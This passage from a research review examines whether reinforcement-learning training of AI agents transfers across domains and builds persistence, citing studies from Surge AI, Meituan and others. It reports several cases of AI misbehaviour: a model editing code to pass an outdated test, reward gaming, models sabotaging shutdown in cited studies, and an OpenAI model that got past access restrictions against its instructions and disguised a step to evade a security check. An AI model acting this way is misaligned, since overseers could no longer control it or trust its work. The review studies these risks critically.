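Its scores also improved on tests from outside Surge AI. The score rose from 68.7 to 76.1 per cent on a benchmark of customer service for an online shop, and from 91.0 to 95.5 per cent on a benchmark of calling several software functions at once. On Toolathlon, the most demanding test, the pass rate rose from 18.8 to 25.6 per cent. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 applications, and the tasks include managing computer clusters and grading coursework.

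The model trained on Corecraft gained nearly as much on Toolathlon as it did in customer service, so it probably learned more than how to help shoppers. Its average gain on Toolathlon was about 60 per cent of its gain on Corecraft, whereas Xi and colleagues' larger model transferred only about 8 per cent of its average gain. Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to Corecraft's quality, diversity and realism.

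Surge AI did not train another copy of GLM-4.6 in a simpler or less realistic environment, so it cannot separate the effects of Corecraft's detail and realism from other causes. GLM-4.6 is about 50 times larger than Xi and colleagues' larger model and may have had more general skill for training to bring out. The tests also resemble Corecraft more than a shopping site resembles a grid of rooms, since both Corecraft and the tests require the model to find the right tool, fill in its inputs correctly and use the result. Surge AI sells such environments, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that detailed, expert-made ones produce general skills.

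Two other Toolathlon results are more relevant to persistence. The number of tasks that the model solved in all three test runs rose from 10 to 19, and its average number of turns per task rose from 27.9 to 33.2. Mehta and colleagues take the extra turns as a sign of more thorough exploration. That is plausible, but they did not count how often the model recovered after an error. Extra turns can also be wasted, and a good agent may take more turns in one environment and fewer in another. In Xi and colleagues' study, training the smaller model on easy BabyAI tasks cut its average from 10.8 turns to 4.2 because it learned to go more directly to its target.

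### From office work to programming

Surge AI has since reported transfer from office tasks to code. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a 122-billion-parameter model, on 363 tasks. The tasks covered spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and other office work, but no software engineering. The table shows percentage scores before and after training.

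| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across applications) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing code repositories) | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The improvement on SWE-Bench Pro is the most surprising. On the 731 tasks the researchers compared, a gain of 5.8 points would mean about 42 more solved, which is more than chance in task selection would usually produce. The smaller improvement on the command-line test is less surprising because the training tasks included work in a terminal. The improvement on Toolathlon may partly reflect a familiar interface, since the training reused some of that benchmark's tools. The researchers ran the full training only once, so they could not measure how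 much results vary between runs.

The tasks also fall into 27 categories and use many different tools, often several in one attempt, so this is no longer a test of one environment. *CrossEnv* (2026) likewise reports gains on outside benchmarks after training on tasks that span several environments. Neither result shows that training in a single office application would have been enough to produce these gains.

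Besides scores, Mehta and colleagues compared how the model worked before and after training. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5 to 73.3 per cent. The average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112, and it spent less effort rereading information it had already retrieved. These changes suggest more careful work, although shorter edits are not always better.

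One programming task required the model to preserve certain control characters when decoding text. The original model did so at first, but then changed the code to pass an old test that required the program to remove them. The model trained on office tasks identified the test as outdated and kept to the requirement. The original model's behaviour is consistent with a proxy goal of passing tests. Training on office tasks may have helped the model keep pursuing the user's goal when a more immediate target conflicted with it.

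A case like this is closer to evidence about goals than a pass rate is, but the researchers looked mainly at pairs where the original model failed and the trained one succeeded, which cannot show how often the trained model missed a requirement that the original had followed. Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the failures first, and the researchers then checked its reports against the records, developing their categories as they went.

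In a blog post on the study, Surge AI presents the result as evidence that training taught the model a general "goal loop": set a goal, act, observe the result, compare it with the goal and repeat. Surge AI describes this as an interpretation of the model's behaviour, not a claim about its internal workings. The paper, however, states that its observations don't establish what caused the transfer.

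Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 high-scoring runs by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and it may have copied that model's habit of checking its work. The researchers evaluated only the combined result of both stages, so the study doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the transfer.

The reward also encouraged activity directly. Normally it was the share of a task's criteria that the attempt met. But if an attempt met less than half of them, the model could receive up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using more than three different tools and finishing normally. An attempt that met no criteria but made six calls with four tools would earn the full 0.40, while one that made a single call and then finished would earn 0.10. Training would therefore favour the more active of two failed attempts. This could teach a model to keep trying, or only to keep calling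 tools. The researchers did not train a copy without this minimum reward to find out which.

Mehta and colleagues had abandoned an earlier reward that scored partial runs, because the model learned to produce beginnings that scored well instead of completing the task. With the final reward, a second pass over the 363 tasks brought no improvement, and performance declined further by the third. They suspect that the model was overfitting and suggest that more varied tasks would help more than further practice on the same ones.

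## Whether persistence carries over to new domains

After training on office work, Surge AI's model ran formal tests in nearly twice as many programming attempts as before. This suggests that persistence carried over to a new domain, but checking one's work is only one part of persistence, and training may strengthen it without strengthening the other parts.

### The parts of persistence

An agent looking for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo can show persistence in at least four ways. A researcher could count each of them in a log of the agent's actions.

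| Part of persistence | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing after an error | The agent acts again after the site rejects its search | Errors followed by another action |
| Trying a different route | It searches a second airline | Next actions that differ from the failed one |
| Checking its work | It opens the booking and compares the date and fare with the request | Finished runs that include a check |
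| Not stopping early | It keeps searching while permitted options remain | Runs that end with permitted options untried |

An agent can have some of these habits and lack others. It might search six airlines and then book the wrong date because it never checks the date. It might also repeat the same search after every error.

Persistence is useful when the next attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding, given what the earlier failures revealed. For example, repeating a flight search makes sense if the site timed out, but not if the search found no matching flights. By this standard, the agent in Xi and colleagues' study that kept repeating nearly the same search was not usefully persistent. When no permitted option remains, an agent should stop and tell the user.

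The same distinctions apply to a model's written reasoning. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) sorts reasoning steps into types. Checking a result against a known condition counts as verification. A step counts as backtracking only if the model abandons a failed line of reasoning for an alternative. A model that notices its mistakes but carries on would therefore score well on verification and poorly on backtracking.

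### How narrow training rewards checking and changing course

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied how these habits develop by training two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a single number game, Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

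The grader scored only the final answer, so it rewarded these habits indirectly. Suppose each of a model's ideas has a 10 per cent chance of working. If the model can try ten independent ideas and recognise a correct one, it solves 65 per cent of problems, compared with 10 per cent if it always submits its first idea. The update then strengthens everything in the successful attempts, including the checks and changes of approach. Training can't strengthen these habits in a model that never shows them.

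Gandhi and colleagues tested whether Llama was missing these habits by training it to imitate worked examples that contained them before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer replies alone did not help. Examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

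When the examples contained four habits, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced the other two, setting intermediate targets and working backwards from the goal. Gandhi and colleagues expect training to strengthen different habits on different tasks. In Countdown, a check takes one line of arithmetic and a wrong attempt has no penalty. On an airline's website, a check may take several page loads, and the model may buy a non-refundable ticket by mistake. Countdown gives a model no practice in weighing the effort of a check against the harm of a mistake.

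Gandhi and colleagues further pre-trained one copy of Llama on mathematical documents rich in the four habits, and another copy on the same amount of mathematical text with few of them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved little. So habits from general mathematical text carried over to Countdown. The researchers did not test whether the habits that Countdown strengthened carried over to anything else.

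Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of phrases such as "let's verify" would have fallen even though the model was still testing combinations. A similar change could make it hard for researchers to tell whether a model persists in a new domain.

### When training encourages repetition

Most training on mathematics ends each attempt at the first answer, so the model never practises responding when told it is wrong. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and then asked it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70 per cent of the cases where the model failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times.

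Public models also repeated themselves more after reinforcement learning. The share of new answers fell from 78.0 to 65.7 per cent in one 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.0 to 15.4 per cent in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* found, in a preliminary look at OLMo checkpoints, that post-training made the model more likely to switch to another action after a failure. The effect may therefore depend on the kind of task and training.

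Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on fewer answers. A model that ignores feedback and gives one particular wrong answer 90 per cent of the time will give that answer five times in a row in 59 per cent of cases. Training that makes a model more reliable on problems it can solve can also make it more likely to repeat a wrong answer on other problems.

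They addressed this by including the retries in training. After a wrong answer, the model saw only a message to try again. A correct answer earned less reward the later it came, and repeated answers incurred a penalty. This raised the success rate over several attempts by up to 14 per cent compared with ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues report that the improvement generalized to other subjects, in tests that included physics, general knowledge and questions about Wikipedia articles. Some of the question sets are multiple-choice, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model that never repeats an answer will get a four-option question right by its fourth attempt, even if it reasons no better than before. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion. It compares several attempts with feedback against the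 same number of independent attempts, which is a fairer test of whether the model uses the feedback.

Agents can get stuck in the same way. During the office-work training that Mehta and colleagues describe, the model sometimes kept sending a tool the wrong type of input until it ran out of context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The researchers responded by shortening the record of corrected retries that the model saw as it worked. Recovery from errors can therefore depend on both what the model has learned and how the harness presents past failures.

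### From coding tasks to longer coding tasks

In October 2026, Surge AI researchers published *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, a larger test of whether careful, persistent work transfers. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. Of these, 1,000 involved changing existing code repositories, and 700 involved other work in a command-line environment. They used only reinforcement learning, with no imitation stage beforehand.

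The reward was the share of checks for the requested behaviour that the model's work passed. In repository tasks, it dropped to zero if the work broke any existing behaviour covered by the tests. A model that passed 3 of 12 checks would receive 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but failed one of 100 existing tests would receive nothing. The model could not see the tests for the requested behaviour, so it had to decide what to check.

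Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on six outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main difference from training | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Same format | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Different harness | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
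| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Multi-hour builds, different harness | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the intervals include zero, but the combined evidence for an improvement is strong. When the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench are counted as one, the pooled gain is 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. These intervals do not account for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained the model only once. The starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from other organisations' published results.

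SWE-Marathon is the benchmark most relevant to persistence. Its tasks require building complete systems, such as a copy of a software library, with time limits of up to ten hours. Experts might need as many as 400 hours for the largest. The original model completed one of the 20 builds, and the trained model completed five. The training included nothing of this length or scope. But the difference of four builds is weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

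To see what had changed, the researchers compared the two models' attempts at the same tasks. One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. In another task, the code had to handle both named and anonymous functions, but the original model tested only anonymous ones, which its code already supported. The trained model first tested the specification's named-function example, then several other forms.

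The closest example of finding another way to complete a task came from SWE-Marathon. The model had to write a decompressor, but the environment had no program to make compressed test files. The trained model first wrote its own compressor, then checked that its decompressor recovered the original files.

Another change concerns the goal more than persistence. A website specification required the model to stop page elements from shifting while keeping the visible design. The original model succeeded partly by deleting two components, which the trained model kept, as the specification required. Training gave no reward for work that broke existing behaviour, which may have encouraged this. The researchers suggest similar links between the other changes and features of the training tasks, but they did not test these links by training copies without those features.

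The original model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested behaviour. The model may have failed the rest because it stopped before checking every requirement, which would be a lack of persistence, or because the remaining requirements were the hardest for it, which would be a lack of ability.

The trained model's median number of steps also fell, from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. By contrast, Surge AI's Corecraft-trained model had improved on Toolathlon while taking more turns.

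As in the office-work study, the paired attempts came from tasks the model solved only after training, so they do not show how common each change was or whether the model developed new faults elsewhere. Surge AI has the same commercial interest here as in its earlier studies.

All six benchmarks involve programming or command-line work. Terminal-Bench 3 includes tasks in science, hardware and media, but the agent still does them by running commands. The study therefore tests transfer to new harnesses, harder problems and longer tasks, not to a very different domain.

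### Pursuing a task against instructions

Training that makes a model more determined to finish a task could also make it less willing to stop when told. He et al. (2025) used their InstrumentalEval scenarios to compare models trained directly by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. Training on human feedback usually also involves reinforcement learning, but the reward is based on which answers people prefer rather than on whether the model reached a correct result. The comparison is therefore more about the kind of reward than about whether a model had reinforcement learning.

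Finished models also differ in size, pre-training data, safety training and general ability, which confounds any comparison between them. A reasoning model may write more about its plans, which gives a judge more text to mark as worrying. Alparslan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by following a single model through training, although their result depended heavily on the checkpoint.

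The tendency also varies between tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that three of the seven tasks in their benchmark produced 84.9 per cent of the shortcuts. They also note that in some studies models sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates to finish simple mathematics tasks, but that follow-up work attributes much of this to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to prompt wording.

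OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case of unwanted persistence outside a benchmark. The company had designed an internal model to work on its own for very long periods. When a restriction blocked this model, it often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around the restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

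In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and after a security check blocked it, it disguised part of what it was doing.

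OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these incidents, and added a monitor that reviews each whole run and can interrupt it. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training the new model to remember them helped it stay within its limits for longer. Some of the unwanted behaviour may therefore have come from forgetting a restriction rather than a stronger drive to finish. Forgetting cannot explain the disguised step, since the model wrote that it was avoiding the security check. OpenAI later restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

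This account does not show whether varied training made the model more persistent. OpenAI does not describe the model's training tasks and did not compare the model with a copy trained on fewer kinds of task. The model was built for longer tasks and may also have been more capable than its predecessors. On the benchmark, the earlier models did not find a way past the restrictions and gave up on posting to GitHub. They may have lacked the persistence or the skill to find one.

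Longer runs also give a model more opportunities to take an unwanted action. If the chance of one is 0.1 per cent at each step, the chance of at least one is about 5 per cent in a run of 50 steps and 63 per cent in a run of 1,000, even though the model's tendency at each step is the same.

### Near and distant transfer

Surge AI's test of working habits spans the widest gap between domains, from office work in training to software engineering in evaluation. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports two changes in the model's behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of retrieved information that repeated something the model had already seen in the same run fell from 22.5 to 14.3 per cent, and the share of runs in which it made another edit after a passing test rose from 5.9 to 12.9 per cent. The second change could reflect a weaker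 tendency to stop early, since a passing test is a tempting place to stop. It could also result from the model testing earlier, when more of the work remained.

Its checks also seem to have improved in held-out office tasks. One task was to match history books with records in several files. The original model extracted 44 books from part of a spreadsheet and treated them as the full list, much as GPT-5.2 did with its first ten orders. The trained model compared two views of the data and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before continuing.

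Ritchie and colleagues found 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that only the trained model solved, but its net gain was about 42 tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, the trained model must have failed about 35 tasks that the original had solved. The figures may not match exactly, because the paper also lists 12 newly solved office tasks when the reported score implies only 11 successes in total. The researchers did not compare the two models' attempts at the tasks that only the original solved. Such a comparison might show whether the trained model had also learned to persist in unhelpful ways.

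Ritchie and colleagues list persistence among the possible explanations for the improvement, along with better exploration, instruction following and tool use. Mehta and colleagues consider whether the model mainly learned to attempt tasks and produce output a grader could score. Such a change could partly explain why the model's score on the office tasks in Toolathlon rose from zero to 16.5 per cent in an earlier evaluation of the same project. It is harder to explain the model's finance score that way, because that score rose 10.1 points from a starting level of 25.0 per cent.

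There is good evidence that training on coding tasks helps a model complete other coding tasks, and some evidence that it makes the model check its work more carefully. The evidence that these gains extend to much longer projects is weaker. For more distant transfer, one training run suggests that a model can carry habits of testing and avoiding repetition from office work to programming, but both domains involve files, software tools and results that a program can check.

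None of these studies measured how often a model continued or changed its approach after a setback in a distant domain while controlling for ability. A test could start each model just after a failed attempt at a task and record whether it stops, repeats the failed action or tries another permitted approach. To control for ability, the test would use only tasks whose remaining steps the model can complete when asked directly.

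## What happens as environments are added

Most experiments on transfer compare one training environment with another. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers have to add environments without adding training time. Several groups have tried this, but their studies differ in what they added.

### Four ways to extend training

People often use "scaling" to describe four different ways of extending an agent's training. For an agent that books flights, developers could add more problems of the same kind, with new dates and cities. They could add new kinds of task on the same website, such as cancelling a booking or claiming compensation for a delay. They could add an environment with different rules, such as a hospital's appointment system. Or they could keep the website and the tasks but change the harness, for example by renaming the search tool or showing the agent screenshots instead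 of text.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that agents need environments with different rules if they are to cope with unfamiliar ones. This position paper defines an environment by its rules for actions, their effects, observations and feedback, so a new goal under the same rules is only a new task. Two environments differ, for the agent's purposes, only if some way of acting would reveal the difference:

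$$d(E,E')=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E),\;P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E')\big)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula takes the largest difference that any policy in the set $\Pi$ can produce. If $d$ is zero, the second environment gives the agent nothing new to learn, however different its code is.

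The formula is better at ruling out duplicates than at measuring breadth. Two online shops could run on the same software but sell different goods. Their records would differ, so $d$ would be above zero, even though an agent could use the same habits in both. Zhang and colleagues treat such cases separately, as one set of rules with different content. They also count a changed set of tools as a new environment, but harness changes are worth keeping separate because renaming a tool doesn't change what it does.

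The main argument is that training on more tasks in one environment improves average performance only in that environment, and performance elsewhere may be different. This is a reason to expect narrow training to fall short, but only an experiment can show how much extra environments help.

### Puzzles that get harder as the model improves

For the largest controlled test, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026, *RLVE*) built 400 puzzle environments by hand. Each has a text template, a program that generates problems and a verifier that scores the answers. In the sorting environment, the model has to put a list of random numbers in ascending order. The verifier gives −1 for an unreadable answer and −0.5 for a list of the wrong length. Otherwise the reward is $(x/N)^{10}$, where $x$ of the $N$ numbers are in the right place, so a list of ten numbers with two swapped earns only about 0.11.

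Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, and many of the generators rely on this. In one puzzle, the model must find a route that follows arrows between points and visits every point exactly once. The generator puts the points in a random order, draws arrows along it to guarantee that a route exists, and then adds more arrows to hide it. Neither program has to solve the puzzle, because the generator starts with a solution and the verifier only has to follow the route that the model proposes.

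Each generator also has a difficulty setting, which starts at level 0. For sorting, the list has about 3 numbers at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20. For each problem, the software picks an environment at random and then a level from that environment's current range. It counts the model's attempts at the top level of the range. After at least 128 attempts (eight problems with 16 attempts each), it calculates the share that were correct. If the share is 90 per cent or more, the top of the range rises by one level. The count then restarts whether or not the level rose. The range never covers more than four levels, so when the top reaches level 10, the model no longer gets problems below level 7.

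To measure the effect of breadth, the researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. One was a 7-billion-parameter base model, and the other three were 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models. The single environment was multiplication. The collection of four added division, sorting and a number game, and each larger collection contained all the smaller ones. For every model, training on a larger collection led to higher accuracy in the 50 held-out environments.

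A model trained on 256 environments did better on unfamiliar puzzles than a model trained on only a few, even though it had less practice in each one. Each update used 128 problems, so each environment came up only about once every two updates. More problems alone could not explain the difference either, because the multiplication generator can produce an unlimited number of them.

However, part of the gain may come from training on puzzles similar to the test puzzles. The 256 training environments include CountdownEqual and SkyscraperSumPuzzle, while the 50 test environments include CountdownClose and SkyscraperPuzzle. Neither of those training puzzles was in the collection of 16. A large random sample will usually include a puzzle similar to any given test puzzle, so the improvement from 16 to 256 reflects both more general reasoning and greater similarity between the training and test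 puzzles. The experiment also used only one collection of each size, so the results may depend on which environments were chosen. For example, a model trained only on logic puzzles might have done better than one trained only on multiplication.

The puzzles are also much simpler than the environments that agents work in. The model reads a problem, reasons and answers once. It can't run code, and it gets no response until the attempt is over. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the collection is closer to 400 kinds of task in one environment than to 400 environments. The results are good evidence that practice with many kinds of puzzle improves reasoning on new kinds, but they don't show how it affects persistence after a setback, because the only setbacks in the puzzles are the model's own reasoning mistakes.

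Zeng and colleagues also tested whether training on the puzzles improves scores on ordinary benchmarks. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic, science and instruction following. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Training it on the old data instead for another 3,600 GPU-hours raised the average by only 0.49 points.

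This is a large difference, but breadth is only one possible reason for it. The old data already covered five subjects. The puzzles were new to the model as well as varied, and their difficulty rose with its ability. A different team trained the comparison model. To show how much of the gain came from novelty, the researchers could have trained the same model on new problems from just a few of their environments and tested it on these benchmarks, but they don't report doing so.

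Their other comparison is fairer. They took a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning and trained one copy on the puzzles and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, for the same number of steps. The copy trained on puzzles scored about two points higher on average. It did better on code, logic and two of the mathematics benchmarks, and about the same on AIME, the school competition. Here too, only the puzzles had their difficulty adjusted.

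### The same number of problems in one environment or four

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, separated the effect of the number of problems from that of the number of environments more directly. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems. Performance levelled off early with both sets, and the larger set brought no proportional gain.

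They then varied the mix of problem types while keeping the total at 20,000 problems, all written by another model. One copy trained only on problems that asked for a function matching a description and some examples. The other trained on 5,000 of these and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting what a function would return, finding an input that would produce a given output, and finding an input that made a test fail.

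The copy trained on all four environments did significantly better on two mathematics benchmarks, although all its training was in code. It was slightly less likely to solve a contest programming problem in one attempt, but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. The other copy improved on easy contest problems but got worse at medium ones, which did not happen to the copy trained on all four. A Llama model trained on the same mixture did better in mathematics than a copy trained on 25,000 real contest problems.

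This experiment varies breadth while keeping the number of problems the same, so it answers a question that the results from WebShop, the simulated shop, left open. But the only environment used alone was the one about writing functions. Predicting what a program returns may be better practice for mathematics, because it requires following a calculation step by step. If so, 20,000 prediction problems might have worked as well as the mixture. The two sets of problems may also have differed in difficulty. Like Zeng and colleagues' puzzles, these problems end after one answer, so the result again concerns the number of task types.

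### Changing the harness and keeping the tasks

An agent can also fail because its tools look different from the ones it trained with. To test this, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13,500 tasks involving files in a workspace and varied only the harness (*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*).

Each of the harness's five parts has three versions. The parts are the instructions, the tools, the format of the results, the method for shortening a long history, and the procedure the agent must follow. One version of the tools gives them meaningless names and adds decoy tools that do nothing. One version of the procedure requires a plan at the start and a progress check every three steps. Combining the versions gives $3^5$, or 243, harnesses.

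Training used 18 of the harnesses, chosen so that each version of each part appears six times and each pair of versions from two different parts appears exactly twice. Two parts have nine possible pairs of versions, so a set balanced in this way must contain a multiple of nine harnesses. A known lower bound for such designs is $1+5(3-1)$, or 11, so 18 is the smallest size that meets both conditions.

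The table shows average success rates on three benchmarks. None of these models trained in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents.

| Model | Tested in | Before training (%) | After training in 1 harness (%) | After training in 18 harnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 18 unfamiliar combinations | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
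| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 18 unfamiliar combinations | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Claude Code | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |

Training in more harnesses barely reduced performance in the original one. On one benchmark, the larger model scored 59.6 per cent in the original harness after training in 18 harnesses, compared with 59.8 per cent after training only in the original.

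However, the results depend heavily on which single harness is used. The table uses the plainest one, with clear tool names and no required procedure. Bai and colleagues also trained the smaller model in three other single harnesses, and all three worked better. The best used altered tool names, decoys, cluttered results, a heavily shortened history and regular progress checks. After training in it alone, the model scored 36.1 per cent in Claude Code, only 1.1 points below the model trained in 18 harnesses. The gap was wider in the unfamiliar combinations, where the scores were 35.8 and 40.9 per cent. Training in one demanding harness therefore gave most of the benefit in Claude Code, while variety added more in the other tests.

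Adding harnesses did not always help either. On the benchmark closest to the training tasks, the smaller model's score in unfamiliar combinations rose from 37.3 per cent after training in one harness to 48.8 after training in three chosen harnesses and 52.8 after training in a balanced set of 18. Training in a random set of 18 led to a score of only 47.9 per cent, slightly lower than with the three chosen harnesses. Training in all 243 also worked less well than training in the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses.

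The fixed training budget may explain this. Training consisted of 300 steps with 16 tasks each, or 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness. With 18 harnesses, each would appear in about 267 pairings, but with 243, each would appear in only about 20. The larger set might have caught up in a longer run.

Bai and colleagues also looked at how the agents worked, which few studies of breadth have done. They had GPT-5.4 score complete runs on six aspects of behaviour, using the same 200 tasks for both kinds of training. One aspect was error recovery, in which the agent notices a failure, changes its approach and carries on. Training in 18 harnesses improved error recovery about as much as keeping track of progress and following the required procedure, and more than the other three aspects.

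This is some of the most relevant evidence so far on persistence, since the tasks stayed the same and only the variety of harnesses changed. But an agent that understands its tools better will also choose a sensible next step after an error more easily, and the scores don't separate that ability from a greater willingness to continue. The training and test tasks were similar, so the result doesn't show that recovery from errors would carry over to very different tasks.

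### How developers build broad mixtures

An environment in which an agent acts over many steps costs much more to build than a puzzle. Barber and Denain's interviewees described mathematics and code as the most plentiful domains, partly because a mathematics problem needs hardly any environment. One said mathematics tasks are easy to make, but training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. Demand is now growing for environments that simulate office work, such as filing expense reports.

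A simulated copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a detailed copy of a complex product like Slack. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, $20,000 would pay for 10 to 100 more tasks in an existing environment. This gives developers a financial reason to add tasks before environments.

Quality is the other limit on growth. The interviewees most consistently demanded graders that models cannot cheat, which take many rounds of testing to build. The founder of one environment company said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher at one laboratory complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Bad tasks also waste computation. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task, 12 times the price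 of a $200 task.

Automation would make it easier to build a broad set of environments. Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading language models build their puzzle environments, but gave up because they could not keep the quality high without human help. The models had trouble writing unambiguous instructions, generators that reliably produced valid and varied problems, and verifiers that could handle every form of answer. They were especially weak at designing puzzles whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. This was a preliminary attempt with 2025 models, so the results may not apply to current ones.

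The Chinese company Meituan has automated much of the work of building a different kind of environment. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in more than 10,000 environments across more than 20 domains. Software takes a short description of a domain, produces a set of tools, designs the databases they need and writes the code. Unit tests and a debugging agent then check the code. More than 95 per cent of the designs end up as working tools.

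Each domain has more than 60 tools, and a map records which tools need the results of others. To make an environment, the software picks a chain of tools from the map and fills the databases so that the chain will work. It is less likely to pick tools it has used before, which keeps the tasks varied. It then writes a task that the chain can solve, a profile of the user and criteria for grading. Several rounds of checks test whether the criteria accept every working solution and reject incomplete ones. The software can also enlarge an environment by adding connected tools.

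Because the tools come before the task, every task has at least one known solution. The drawback is that environments from one domain share tools and databases. If 10,000 environments were spread evenly over 20 domains, there would be 500 in each. Two environments in the same domain might differ in their tools as well as their data, but they are still much more alike than a payroll system and a code repository, so the number of domains may be a better guide to breadth than the number of environments.

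The Meituan LongCat Team also adds faults to the environments, in increasing amounts, because real tools and users are unreliable. This might train persistence directly, since an agent that stops at the first fault would receive less reward. The team presents the faults as a way to make the model more robust, which again concerns success rates.

The finished model scored 88.2 per cent on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and the team credits the range of environments for the model's ability to handle unfamiliar tools. The score doesn't isolate the effect of that range, because the model was also trained on many synthetic examples of agents doing tasks before reinforcement learning. The team then trained separate specialist models for different domains and merged them into one.

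Fang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, also generate varied simulated environments automatically. They train their model, AgentScaler, in two stages, first on general agent skills and then on particular domains. On several benchmarks, it became better at choosing and calling software functions. Because the second stage is specialised, it is harder to credit the whole improvement to the variety of environments.

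### Why the leading models don't settle the question

The most capable agents come from laboratories that probably have the largest collections of environments. The agents' success in many domains is weaker evidence for the effect of breadth than it seems, because these laboratories do not publish their training mixtures, so outsiders can't tell which domains the agents generalized to and which they were trained on.

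If a new model handles an unusual payroll program well, it may have generalized from other office software, or its developers may have bought a copy of that program and trained the model in it. The score would be the same either way. Testing generalization requires environments that the model has never trained in, and only its developers know which those are.

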